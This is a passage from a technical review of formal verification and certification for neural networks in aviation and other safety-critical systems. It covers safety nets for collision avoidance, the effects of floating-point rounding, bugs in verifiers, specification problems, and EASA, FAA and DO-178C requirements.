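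Certainty is hard to achieve because engineers must calculate S correctly, the monitor must allow for every manoeuvre the intruder could make in the next second, and the switch must happen in time. The monitor and the backup also become safety-critical software, but they can be conventional programs, which aviation already has methods to assure.

A monitor can instead check the inputs and raise an alarm when they look unlike the training data. Cofer lists such a monitor among the options for machine-learning components. A monitor gives weaker assurance because a network can be wrong on an ordinary input, as Boeing's was in the head-on encounter.

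### Safety nets

A safety net avoids predictions in flight by storing corrections for the network's errors beforehand, as described earlier for networks that replace a lookup table. In flight, a check module returns the stored advisory if the current input is among the corrections, and otherwise runs the network. A less accurate network only increases the number of corrections that must be stored.

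Damour and colleagues applied this design to ACAS Xu. They divided the input space into boxes with neighbouring table entries at their corners, and required for each box that

advisories of the network in the box ⊆ advisories of the table at the corners.

In 87% of the boxes, the table has only one advisory, so the network must give that advisory at every point inside. DeepPoly, a fast, incomplete verifier, checked the boxes in about 15 minutes. Reluplex and another exact solver then needed 48 to 63 hours for the boxes DeepPoly had left undecided. The safety net covers every box that fails.

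The full input space has about 37 billion boxes. To make the work manageable, the team assumed equal altitude and fixed the aircraft's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414, which left 304,000 boxes. They justify these speeds as the worst case "most of the time". That is not enough for a deterministic guarantee, because other speeds are sometimes worse, and the collisions Bak and Tran found depended strongly on speed.

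Overall agreement between the network and the table is also a poor measure of quality. At ranges beyond 10,000 feet, 95% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict", which is easy to learn. At ranges below 5,000 feet, about three-quarters are strong turns, and the networks were less accurate at short range.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, by a team from the German Aerospace Center, replaces the boxes with single grid points. The team built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, which are simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance. They ran each network on every entry of its table.

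| System | Networks | Grid points | Agreement of the networks | Size of the networks | Size of the stored corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 40 | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.2 MiB | 1.5 MiB |
| VCAS | 9 | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.4 MiB | 221 MiB |

Computing an answer takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second on a workstation, and the system needs only one per second. The team compares the safety nets' sizes with the 4 GiB that a full table for ACAS X would need, but this comparison favors the design because HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems. A table storing just the advisory for each grid point, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety net needs in each case. A more compact format could reduce the VCAS safety net to an estimated 20 MiB, which is smaller than the one-byte table but larger than a table that packs two advisories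 into each byte.

The guarantee depends on the reference table being correct. Rounding inputs to the nearest grid point can also change the system's behaviour, because the original ACAS X tables interpolate between entries. The boxes used by Damour and colleagues don't require rounding, but a system that rounds its inputs is easier to analyse over whole encounters, because a method like Bak and Tran's can check it cell by cell.

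The number of grid points must also stay manageable. HCAS fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second. With the full range of speeds and distances, the team estimates that each network would have about 1.2 billion states, some 22,000 times as many as in HCAS. If the networks still erred on 0.35% of those states and each correction took 21 bytes, the corrections for 40 networks would fill about 3.5 gigabytes, while recent flight management computers have 512 megabytes of memory.

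### Bearing life and structural stress

Formal methods have also been applied to maintenance, where a wrong answer is less dangerous. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises a 2023 joint project with Collins Aerospace on a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings. Ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance.

In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) describe the verification of a convolutional network that estimates the remaining life of equipment. They translated its requirements into mathematical properties, mainly stability and monotonicity. Stability means that a small disturbance of the input changes the estimate only a little. Monotonicity means that the estimate moves only in the expected direction as an input changes. For example, growing signs of wear should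 not lengthen the estimated life.

These requirements apply to all inputs, but the verifier could not check them over the whole input space. The team therefore checked local versions around the points in the test dataset. They first used abstract interpretation to try to prove each property, then used simulation to search for counterexamples. A property remains open if neither step settles it.

The proofs cover the neighbourhoods of the test points. The team left it to future work to determine whether these neighbourhoods represent all inputs and to bound the approximation error. The project also relied on statistical methods to assess data quality. EASA concludes that formal methods can support several of its certification objectives but that the tools need to scale better. The tools have improved since, and verifiers settled every bearing-life instance in the 2026 competition.

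Even a small network can fail a simple property. ANITI (2024), an artificial intelligence institute in Toulouse, describes a prototype that predicts structural stresses from the loads on an aircraft. It has two hidden layers with 165 units and 81 outputs. At about 45% of 1,000 test points, a small change in the input moved the output further than the engineers allowed. A search for adversarial inputs that needs little compute found all of these cases, so the exact solver had to check only the few points that remained unsettled. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024), who published the work behind this case, cite ForMuLA as a concrete example of formal methods in learning assurance.

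### Why cameras are different

All these components take short lists of measurements as input, and the methods depend on these inputs being small. A safety net needs a reference answer for every grid point, which is infeasible for images. Closed-loop analysis needs equations that compute the network's input from the aircraft's state. For ACAS Xu these are a few lines of trigonometry, but for a camera they would have to describe the runway, the light and the weather.

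Specifications are the other obstacle. Cofer calls perception the hardest function to verify because the networks are large and clear requirements are lacking. Cofer expects that networks with a few numerical inputs could be approved even at level A, given a full assurance process and a justification that they have no unintended behaviour. Complex networks, in Cofer's view, cannot yet meet these objectives.

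The published cases also give little evidence of how often verification would succeed on a new component. Researchers choose problems that their tools can handle, and several simplified the problem until they could complete a proof, by fixing the speeds or checking only around test points. Such choices affect counterexamples less. Anyone can replay Bak and Tran's collisions on the original networks, and the collisions count against those networks however they were found.

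## Why a proof may not hold for the deployed system

A verifier proves statements about a mathematical description of a network, but the deployed code rounds its results. The verifier may also have a bug, the proved property may not cover the real hazard, and the environment may behave in ways nobody modelled. Researchers have made far more progress on rounding and bugs than on the other two problems.

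### Rounding and the order of sums

Most verifiers assume the network calculates with real numbers. Deployed networks usually run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep 24 binary digits, so each operation can add a relative error of up to 2⁻²⁴, about 6 in 100 million. The result also depends on the order of operations. In this format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors divide long sums among parallel units, and the order can change from one run to the next.

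Rounding can break a property that holds in real arithmetic. For example, the exact value of the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), always rises with x. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in 32-bit code the output falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. ReLU networks with non-negative weights stay monotonic if the code always adds terms in the same sequence, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers.

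Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can also invalidate robustness proofs. They checked image classifiers with the complete verifier MIPVerify, then found images that the running network misclassified even though the verifier had ruled them out. They tested several standard implementations of the same network, on CPUs and GPUs, and had to search for failures in each one separately because their rounding errors differed.

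These failures involved images for which the proof had only just succeeded. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked whether ordinary certified images are also at risk. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at distances of about 10⁻⁶ or less. A search over the test images found none at the distances used in practice.

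The risk is much greater if an attacker supplies the network. Murray altered the weights of a digit classifier so that its rounding errors grew about a million-fold, while its behaviour in real arithmetic stayed almost the same. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates were false, about 8% of those issued.

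Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that recognise 98% of digits on one computing platform but almost none on another. None of the eight verifiers they tested reliably detected a network whose behaviour depended on the precision of the arithmetic. An assessor who receives a network from an outside supplier therefore can't rely on a proof that doesn't account for the platform.

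### Proofs that allow for rounding

Sound floating-point analysis adds a proven limit on rounding error to the proof. The standard model of a single operation is

computed result = exact result × (1 + δ) + η,

where |δ| is at most u = 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers and η is a minute extra error for results near zero. In a sum of n products, the error is at most about nu times the sum of the products' absolute values. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, nu is about 0.0002.

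Murray carries this limit through the network layer by layer. If Dₗ bounds the total deviation after layer l, then

Dₗ = αₗ Dₗ₋₁ + βₗ,

where αₗ is roughly the most that the layer can stretch a distance and βₗ is the layer's own rounding error. The program also checks that no number grows too large for the format. It then certifies a picture x at distance ε if, for every competing class,

margin at x − Lε − (E₀ + E₁) > 0.

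L limits how fast the margin can change in real arithmetic. E₀ bounds the rounding error at x, and E₁ bounds it at every picture within ε of x. The proof needs both error bounds because the deployed code rounds when it computes the margin at x and again when it computes the margin at a nearby picture.

The table shows how much this reduces certified accuracy. HIGGS is a particle-physics task, and the two EMNIST sets contain handwritten characters. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measurements to tighten the error limits.

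| Task | Accuracy | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, with rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 98.40% | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 89.10% | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.74% | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS | 71.91% | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 83.07% | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 83.59% | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

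The loss is small except on CIFAR-10, where inputs are large relative to the certified distance and rounding errors therefore take up more of the margin. The method rejected every false certificate that Murray found. It takes a few milliseconds per input, but it is useless for 16-bit numbers, where nu reaches 1.5 for a CIFAR-10 image.

The error limit Murray uses for a sum is loose enough to cover every order of addition, so Murray doesn't need to find the worst one. This partly answers Szász and colleagues, who suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. But the certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and convolutional networks often use faster algorithms with different errors.

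Engineers can also keep the platform fixed. Szász and colleagues point out that bound propagation is sound for deployed code if the code always performs its operations in the same order and the verifier matches that order, precision and rounding exactly. An aircraft computer running one fixed program comes much closer to this than a graphics processor does.

A more direct approach is to verify the deployed C code with tools for conventional software, but these tools are not ready. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small problems with known answers, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools returned a correct verdict on 11% of the problems, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the rest. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

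### Quantised and converted networks

Quantisation replaces floating-point numbers with short integers, often of 8 bits, to save memory and energy. The quantised network is a different function, so a proof about the original does not apply to it without a proven limit on how much the two networks' outputs differ. One advantage of verifying the quantised network itself is that integer sums don't depend on the order of addition unless they overflow. But *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) explains that mainstream verifiers work with real numbers and that integer networks need different encodings.

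A proof may also fail to hold because the network was converted before verification. Developers usually translate a network into ONNX, a common exchange format, and then assume that what they prove about the ONNX version also holds for the original code. Cordeiro and colleagues found that ONNX doesn't specify the order of operations or the exact meaning of some of them. Its documentation describes convolution in a single sentence without a formula. A working group has started on a stricter version for safety-related systems.

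### Bugs in the verifier

A verifier is a complicated program optimised for speed, and even the winner of the 2026 competition gave one wrong answer. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to expose such errors. They trained 26 small networks to make mistakes at chosen points near the edge of the input regions and to resist attacks elsewhere, then kept 206 of these planted counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find.

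α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, in one of their two splitting modes, reported false proofs for all ten planted counterexamples in two of the networks. Both relied on the same library for their bounds. For average pooling, a layer that averages small patches of an image, the library assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap or leave gaps. When they did, it returned wrong bounds without any warning. The developers have since corrected it. A 2023 version of the verifier Marabou reported false proofs for 19 of 20 counterexamples in two vision transformers. Its developers suspect the connection to an external solver, but the exact cause remains unknown.

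Agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share code, because they may share bugs, just as two similar networks may fail on the same inputs. Planted counterexamples can reveal bugs in a verifier but can't establish that none remain. PyRAT made no false claims on the networks tested, which is encouraging but only a test result.

### Proofs that a small program can check

An assessor doesn't have to trust the verifier if it writes out its proof for a much simpler program to check. Branch and bound makes this possible because it ends in separate cases. In each case, a violation would have to satisfy a list of linear inequalities, Ax ≤ b, and the verifier must show that this list has no solution. A Farkas certificate does so with a list of multipliers λ. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the checker has to test only three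 conditions:

λ ≥ 0,  λᵀA = 0,  λᵀb < 0.

If they hold, multiplying the inequalities by λ and adding them up gives 0 on the left and a negative number on the right, which is a contradiction.

Suppose the property to prove for the earlier two-unit network is y ≤ 2.5. When both units are active, y = 2x₁, so a violation requires x₁ ≤ 1 and −2x₁ ≤ −2.5. Doubling the first inequality and adding the second gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.5. The certificate is λ = (2, 1), and a checker can confirm it with a few multiplications, however long the verifier took to find it.

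*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a proof as a tree of the verifier's splits, with one of these certificates at the end of every branch. The checker must also confirm that no case is missing. Each step that tightens a limit by reasoning through a ReLU needs its own rule.

Cordeiro and colleagues report that Marabou can produce checkable proofs, but its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, which brings back the rounding problem. Another checker, built in Imandra, a language designed for proving programs correct, calculates exactly but runs more slowly. The verification competition does not yet require checkable proofs, though Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal. A checked proof rules out mistakes in the verifier's reasoning, but it still applies only to the real-number network unless the proof rules also account for rounding.

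### Machine-checked verifiers and AI-written proofs

Developers can also prove that the verifier itself is correct. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) did this for the core of VeRAPAk, a verifier that divides the input region and searches for violations. They modelled its partitioning algorithm in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that the algorithm is correct and always finishes. The proof covers only the Dafny model, so developers still need to show that the working program matches the model.

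A tool with a machine-checked proof of correctness can also issue false certificates for a deployed network. Murray found such certificates from a certifier that had been formally proven correct and used exact fractions throughout. The proof assumed that the network also computed with exact fractions, but deployed networks use rounded arithmetic.

AI is reducing the labour this kind of work takes. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop the theory, formalise it in the proof assistant Rocq and write the certifier. Rocq checks every step of a proof regardless of who wrote it, so Murray could concentrate on auditing the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems. Murray does not estimate the labour saved, but a single author completed the theory, its formal proof, a certifier of about 2,000 lines and tests on six tasks. The certifier is written in Python and has not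 been formally proved correct. On three networks, its real-arithmetic part exactly reproduced the results of the earlier verified tool.

If proofs become easy to produce, the assessor's main task will be deciding whether the theorem is the right one. There is not yet a good way to decide this for a component that works with camera images.

### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian

The requirement "if the picture contains a pedestrian, the network reports one" is hard to turn into a formal specification. The output condition is easy to write, but the input condition would have to define every array of pixel values that shows a pedestrian, whether near or far, in sunlight or rain, or half hidden behind a van. Labeled examples don't define that set, and a developer who had a formula that did could use it as the detector instead of a network.

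Cordeiro and colleagues describe how developers usually approximate the unknown set of realistic inputs with small regions around known examples, then prove local robustness in each region. This is a poor substitute for proving correctness, because a model can give the same wrong answer throughout a region. In Murray's HIGGS results, the certifier that ignores rounding proved 82.88% of test inputs robust, but only 62.69% were both robust and correctly classified. About a fifth of all test inputs were therefore certified as robust but misclassified.

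Zhou and colleagues trained the SoundnessBench networks on random inputs with random labels, so there was nothing meaningful to learn. Verifiers still proved one group of these networks robust on nearly half of the ordinary inputs.

Local robustness, which requires that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged, can be the wrong requirement. A collision-avoidance network must change its advice somewhere, and situations on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close. Only a network that always gives the same answer is locally robust everywhere. Researchers have therefore proposed definitions of robustness that exempt inputs on which the network is not confident, but these still don't cover glare, dirt or unusual viewpoints.

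### Better specifications

One response is to define the region by a physical change instead of a pixel distance. The MetaRoom benchmark does this for camera movement, but only for tiny movements. One reason may be that it takes the lowest and highest value each pixel reaches during the movement and allows every combination of values within those ranges. The resulting set contains vastly more images than the movement could produce, and it grows quickly as the movement gets larger.

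A generative input model avoids this by producing only related sets of pixel values. In one benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues, a generator draws the view from a car, given the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers describing the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier must show that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. A safety engineer can understand this property without looking at individual pixels. Another benchmark uses a generator that has learned how handwriting slants.

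As with the taxiing aircraft, these proofs cover only images the generator can produce. In the car benchmark, the generator and the distance estimator also come from the same training process, so they could be consistent with each other but both inaccurate for real images. Engineers can compare generated images with real ones, but this is a statistical test whose result may not hold when conditions change.

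Specification languages have improved as well. Cordeiro and colleagues criticised the first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's language, because it could describe only one network at a time and needed a couple of thousand lines to express a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and supports several networks and nonlinear formulas. Two research languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, let engineers write properties at a higher level and translate them for verifiers. Vehicle can also pass the result to a proof assistant for use in a proof about the surrounding program. These languages reduce translation errors, but someone must still define concepts such as "pedestrian".

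In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues consider an error rate the more natural requirement for perception. People label a sample of pictures, and the specification limits how often the network's output may differ from their labels. This uses human judgement in place of the missing formula, but it gives a bound from sampled tests rather than a proof over a region.

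### Proofs about the surrounding world

Even a perfect specification of the component would not establish that the whole system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs to the system's effects on its surroundings. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm.

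The closed-loop studies of ACAS Xu are a small example. Their world model consists of the equations of motion for two aircraft, the specification is that they do not collide, and the verifier is reachability analysis.

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof guarantees statements about symbols, not about the physical world. Many of the threats that worry people most involve systems such as human biology, which nobody can model accurately enough. Even with a good model, it is often impossible to measure the starting conditions in the necessary detail.

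A world model doesn't have to be accurate if it is cautious. For example, engineers don't need to predict what an intruder aircraft will do if the model allows every manoeuvre within the aircraft's physical limits. But if the model allows too much, the safety property becomes false. If a faster, hostile intruder can always force a collision, no avoidance system can be proved safe against it. Engineers then have to assume that no such intruder will appear, and the proof can't establish that this assumption is true.

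Dickson's objection is stronger for some systems than for others. Engineers have well-tested equations for two aircraft and can measure the variables in flight, but a model of a city street would have to include pedestrians, drivers and weather. Bensalem and colleagues, writing before this debate, likewise saw open and changing environments as a main obstacle. They proposed deriving statistical guarantees from simulations of the whole system, which avoids a complete proof but still requires a simulator that resembles the real world closely enough.

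Developments since 2024, such as AI-written formal proofs, have helped with the verifier more than with the world model. The world models in the 2026 verification competition are still tiny. In one benchmark, verifiers must show that a controller keeps a small drone stable, with a trained network serving as the model of the drone's motion. The whole problem has six inputs and 275 parameters, and a proof would apply to the learned motion but might not hold for the real drone.

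AI could help build larger world models too, but proof alone can't show that a model matches reality. That takes measurements, which cover only the conditions tested. A runtime monitor can compare the model's predictions with sensor readings and switch to a fallback when the two disagree. This protects the system only if the monitor detects the disagreement while there is still time to act.

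## What certification rules ask for

An applicant with a proof or a failure bound must still show a regulator which requirement it satisfies. Aviation has the most detailed requirements for machine-learning components, although most are still drafts. Other industries largely rely on older software standards and have only begun to add to them.

### What EASA wants measured

In March 2024 EASA published Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, which sets out the objectives it expects to ask applicants to meet until formal rules exist. The paper covers systems that assist people (level 1 AI) or share tasks with them under human oversight (level 2 AI). These levels describe a system's authority and are separate from the assurance levels. Where practicable, the paper gives an objective "anticipated means of compliance", which are the kinds of evidence EASA expects to accept. A formal guarantee could help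 meet five of the objectives.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Evidence EASA anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Provide quantifiable generalisation bounds | Bounds from learning theory or from a large test set |
| LM-12 | Verify that the trained model is stable over the whole operating domain | Cases with realistic disturbances, such as sensor noise |
| LM-13 | Verify that the trained model is robust in adverse conditions | Test cases, possibly formal methods |
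| LM-14 | Check the generalisation bounds on test data | Records showing that the bounds hold |
| IMP-06 | Verify that converting the model for its target computer has not harmed its properties | Specific methods, such as formal ones |

For LM-04, EASA describes a bound that keeps the gap between the error in development and the error in operation below ε with probability above 1 − δ. It doesn't prescribe values for ε or δ. Because bounds from learning theory are often too loose for large networks, EASA also lets applicants use the testing phase to derive a bound that doesn't depend on the model's complexity. This is a bound from sampled tests, so a network of any size could meet the objective if engineers can collect enough independent test cases.

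LM-14 is a weak check because test data can expose a bound that is too low, but a uselessly high bound passes automatically. The bound of 15 that the MLEAP project calculated for its dent detector would almost certainly pass. An assessor therefore has to check both that the bound holds and how tight it is. If the bound came from a test set, checking it on the same data would prove nothing, so the applicant would need a second test set.

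### Stability and robustness

LM-12 is ambitious as worded, since only a proof can cover every input in an operating domain. EASA anticipates more modest evidence from selected cases that include normal conditions, edges and corners of the domain, and singular points. The applicant proposes the acceptable limits, and the disturbances should be representative of the operating domain.

A related objective, LM-16, asks applicants to evaluate performance for all pairs of operating parameters. Suppose engineers describe the domain by ten parameters, such as sun angle and visibility, and divide each into four ranges. A few dozen well-chosen tests can cover all 720 pairs of ranges from different parameters, but there are about a million combinations of all ten. A test programme that covers every pair can therefore miss a failure that occurs only when low sun, a wet runway and a steep approach coincide.

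For LM-13, EASA asks for tests in conditions such as snow and fog, on inputs outside the expected distribution, and on adversarial inputs. It calls formal methods promising for this objective but limited to local evaluations. That limit still holds for networks that process camera images, but verifiers can now cover the whole operating range of networks with a handful of inputs.

EASA also suggests using mixed-integer solvers to find inputs that make the model fail, then adding those inputs to the training data. This is the easiest way to use a verifier in a certification project, because engineers can confirm a counterexample without trusting the tool. But a search that finds no counterexamples can count toward certification only if the tool is sound.

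### Carrying properties over to the aircraft

EASA uses its strongest language about formal methods for IMP-06, where it expects specific verification methods, such as formal ones, to be necessary. The applicant first lists the properties that conversion must preserve and then shows that it has preserved them.

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose a way to do this with an error budget. Suppose a requirement allows a distance estimate to be wrong by at most 12 metres, and the trained model is never wrong by more than 10.5 metres on the test data. The deployed model still meets the requirement on those data if its outputs never differ from the trained model's by more than 1.5 metres. The general rule is

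M(f, f₁) ≤ R − g and max |f₁ − f₂| ≤ ε together imply M(f, f₂) ≤ R,

where f is the correct answer, f₁ the trained model, f₂ the deployed one, M the error measure and R its limit. The implementation engineer has to find a budget g and a tolerance ε that make the rule true. For the largest error and the average absolute error, g equals ε. For a classifier, the engineer counts how many correct answers could change if every score moved by ε in the worst direction.

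How small ε can be depends on how exactly the developers specify the calculation. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail: the mathematical formulas alone, the number format, the order of every operation, and the way the operations use the hardware. At the fourth level, the two models' predictions are identical bit for bit.

The method evaluates these differences on a dataset, so it carries over test results but not proofs about input regions. Carrying over those proofs would require a proven limit on the difference. The choice of hardware also matters because existing hardware guidance, EASA notes, does not cover features particular to graphics processors, including pipelines whose timing can vary.

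### The limit on assurance levels

Meeting all five objectives would not yet qualify a component for the most critical functions. Issue 2 states that EASA will initially accept no component containing learned items at level A or B. It gives two reasons: operators have little experience with the guidance, and some means of compliance for the hardest objectives at the highest levels don't exist yet. Better guarantees could help supply the missing means of compliance, but operators can gain experience only through use in service.

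For unsupervised learning, where the training examples have no labels, EASA will accept only level D in aircraft, partly because generalisation bounds are even less mature there. Aviation designers can sometimes assign an item a lower assurance level when independent items back it up, but EASA forbids this for items inside a learned component. The ban does not seem to exclude designs such as Durand and colleagues' landing system, in which the runway detector as a whole gets level C because other equipment checks it.

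When applicants cannot meet every objective in full, EASA lets them compensate for gaps in learning assurance and explainability with a monitor that can hand over to a conventional backup. It does not accept such a monitor as a substitute for the safety assessment.

EASA has published two further drafts since 2024, and neither appears to have opened levels A and B.

- **NPA 2025-07**, a Notice of Proposed Amendment of 10 November 2025, turns the guidance into proposed specifications. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes the proposal as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and ruling out learning during operation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second notice, planned for 2026, will apply the framework to the rules for each aviation domain.
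- **Proposed Issue 03** of the Concept Paper followed on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) announced that it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with a remote human or none at all. Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA's consultation page still calls the document a proposal.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay, reports that under Issue 03 a system with a demonstrated net safety benefit could have its required assurance level lowered by one step, except where a failure would be catastrophic. That might bring some level B functions down to level C. The idea is only a proposal, and EASA's announcement does not mention it.

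EUROCAE and SAE, which write aviation standards, are jointly preparing an industry standard with a similar limit, designated ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that the first release will cover only levels C and D, because the working group has not agreed on guidance for A and B. The standard follows a W-shaped process in which developers specify, train and verify the model, write an exact description of it, then implement that description and verify the result. The paper gives mid-2026 as the expected publication date, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

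The limit roughly matches what developers have demonstrated. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites work that fits machine learning, including a classifier for runway signs, into conventional assurance up to level C. It argues that standard verification and validation are not enough above that level.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has started from individual products instead of a general framework. When a design raises an issue that existing rules don't cover, the agency and the applicant use a document called an issue paper to agree on the evidence. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA favours starting with low-criticality functions, and its first approvals will cover only models that no longer learn once installed.

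Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case from Cofer's company, Collins Aerospace. A small neural network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose this function because it is only level D and the pilot makes the decision. The company submitted a description of the network and its operating domain, the training data and process, and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can show compliance. It did not relax its requirements for the network, even though the network is only one part of a larger program.

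The FAA has also criticised draft ED-324 for focusing on how developers build a model and not enough on the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the deployed model: precision, behaviour inside and outside the operating domain, expected error, confidence in the output, sensitivity to changes in the input, and completeness of the data. Several of these correspond closely to formal guarantees. A sampled-test bound limits expected error at a stated confidence, and a Lipschitz constant limits sensitivity.

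The FAA's route may therefore be easier for an applicant with a strong proof but an unusual development process. However, an agreement about one product gives the next applicant little certainty. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe only one case, at level D, which is not evidence of how the FAA would treat a learned component at level A.

### Credit for proofs under older software rules

DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants replace some reviews and tests of conventional avionics software with formal analysis, even at level A. Airbus had used proofs in place of unit tests for some flight software before then.

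The supplement sets conditions that many neural-network verifiers would struggle to meet. The analysis must be sound, which rules out tools that report a property as proved when a search finds no violation. A bound on a failure rate doesn't qualify either, because it does not prove the property. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, which the exchange format ONNX does not fully provide. Applicants must justify every assumption, including those about the target computer, so a verifier that assumes real-number arithmetic needs a further argument about rounding. Even with a complete proof, applicants must run tests on the target computer.

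A more basic difficulty is detecting behaviour that no requirement calls for. In conventional testing, engineers look for it by measuring which parts of the code their tests execute, since code that no test reaches may have no requirement behind it. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that this measure is useless for a neural network, because every input passes through all of its units and a single test can reach 100% coverage. An applicant who replaces tests with proofs under DO-333 must instead show that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing beyond them. The ACAS Xu networks could perhaps meet this condition, since a lookup table defines their correct outputs, but a pedestrian detector, which has no such table, could not.

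Complete requirements can still be wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software broadly did what its requirements specified. Those requirements let it push the nose down based on one faulty sensor, so a proof that the code met them would have succeeded. Levy and Perl repeat a claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178, but this depends on whether following wrong requirements counts as a failure.

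### Qualifying the tools

DO-330 sets out how to qualify a tool, which means gathering evidence that engineers can rely on it. A tool needs qualification when it automates or replaces a required activity and nobody checks its output. DO-178C assigns the tool a qualification level from 1 (strictest) to 5, based on the tool's role and the assurance level of the software.

| Role of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
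|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the airborne software, such as a converter from network to code | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Checks the software, and its results replace other checks or development steps | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Checks the software and replaces nothing else | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The converter faces far stricter demands than the verifier because it can put an error into the aircraft, while a verifier can only fail to detect one. At level 5, the applicant mainly has to show that the tool does its job in the intended setting. Level 4 also requires evidence about the tool's own requirements and development. That evidence is hard to produce for a research verifier that changes every year, but assessors need it because verifiers can be wrong, as when the shared library led two leading tools to report false proofs.

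If a small program independently checks every proof, engineers can qualify that checker instead of the verifier. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, similarly says that AI-based tools may not need qualification if their outputs are fully and independently verified. An AI system that writes proofs for a qualified checker would meet this condition, though people would still have to review the statement it proved.

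### Robustness standards

The international committee for AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, writes standards that any industry can use. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) sets out how to assess a neural network's robustness with formal methods. It describes four kinds of property:

- *stability*, whether the output stays the same throughout a set of inputs
- *sensitivity*, how much the output varies
- *relevance*, how much each input contributes to the output
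- *reachability*, whether a system controlled by the network can enter a given set of states

An applicant can use these definitions to write a specification that an assessor will recognise. The definitions don't specify how large the set of inputs should be or how much variation is acceptable, so a network can be assessed against the standard and still be unfit for its purpose.

Two related documents are still drafts. ISO/IEC 24029-3 covers statistical methods for assessing robustness, and ISO/IEC 42119-3 covers the verification and validation of whole AI systems, including formal methods and simulation. Separate documents for proofs and statistics are useful because assessors can easily confuse a certified region with a measured failure rate.

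### Cars, industrial plants and nuclear power

Older standards outside aviation also give some credit for proofs. For cars, ISO 26262 rates formal verification of software units as "recommended" at its two strictest levels, but not "highly recommended". ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) supplements it for learned components, and *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) describes this supplement as the automotive specification for AI assurance. For industrial plants, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 highly recommends formal proof at its strictest level and advises against using AI to correct faults at every level except the lowest. Nuclear standards offer the best opportunity to use sampled tests as evidence. IEC 61226 suggests claiming a failure rate no lower than about one in 10,000 demands for a single software-based system. By the zero-failure rule, about 30,000 independent and realistic demands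 without failure would support that claim.

### The EU AI Act

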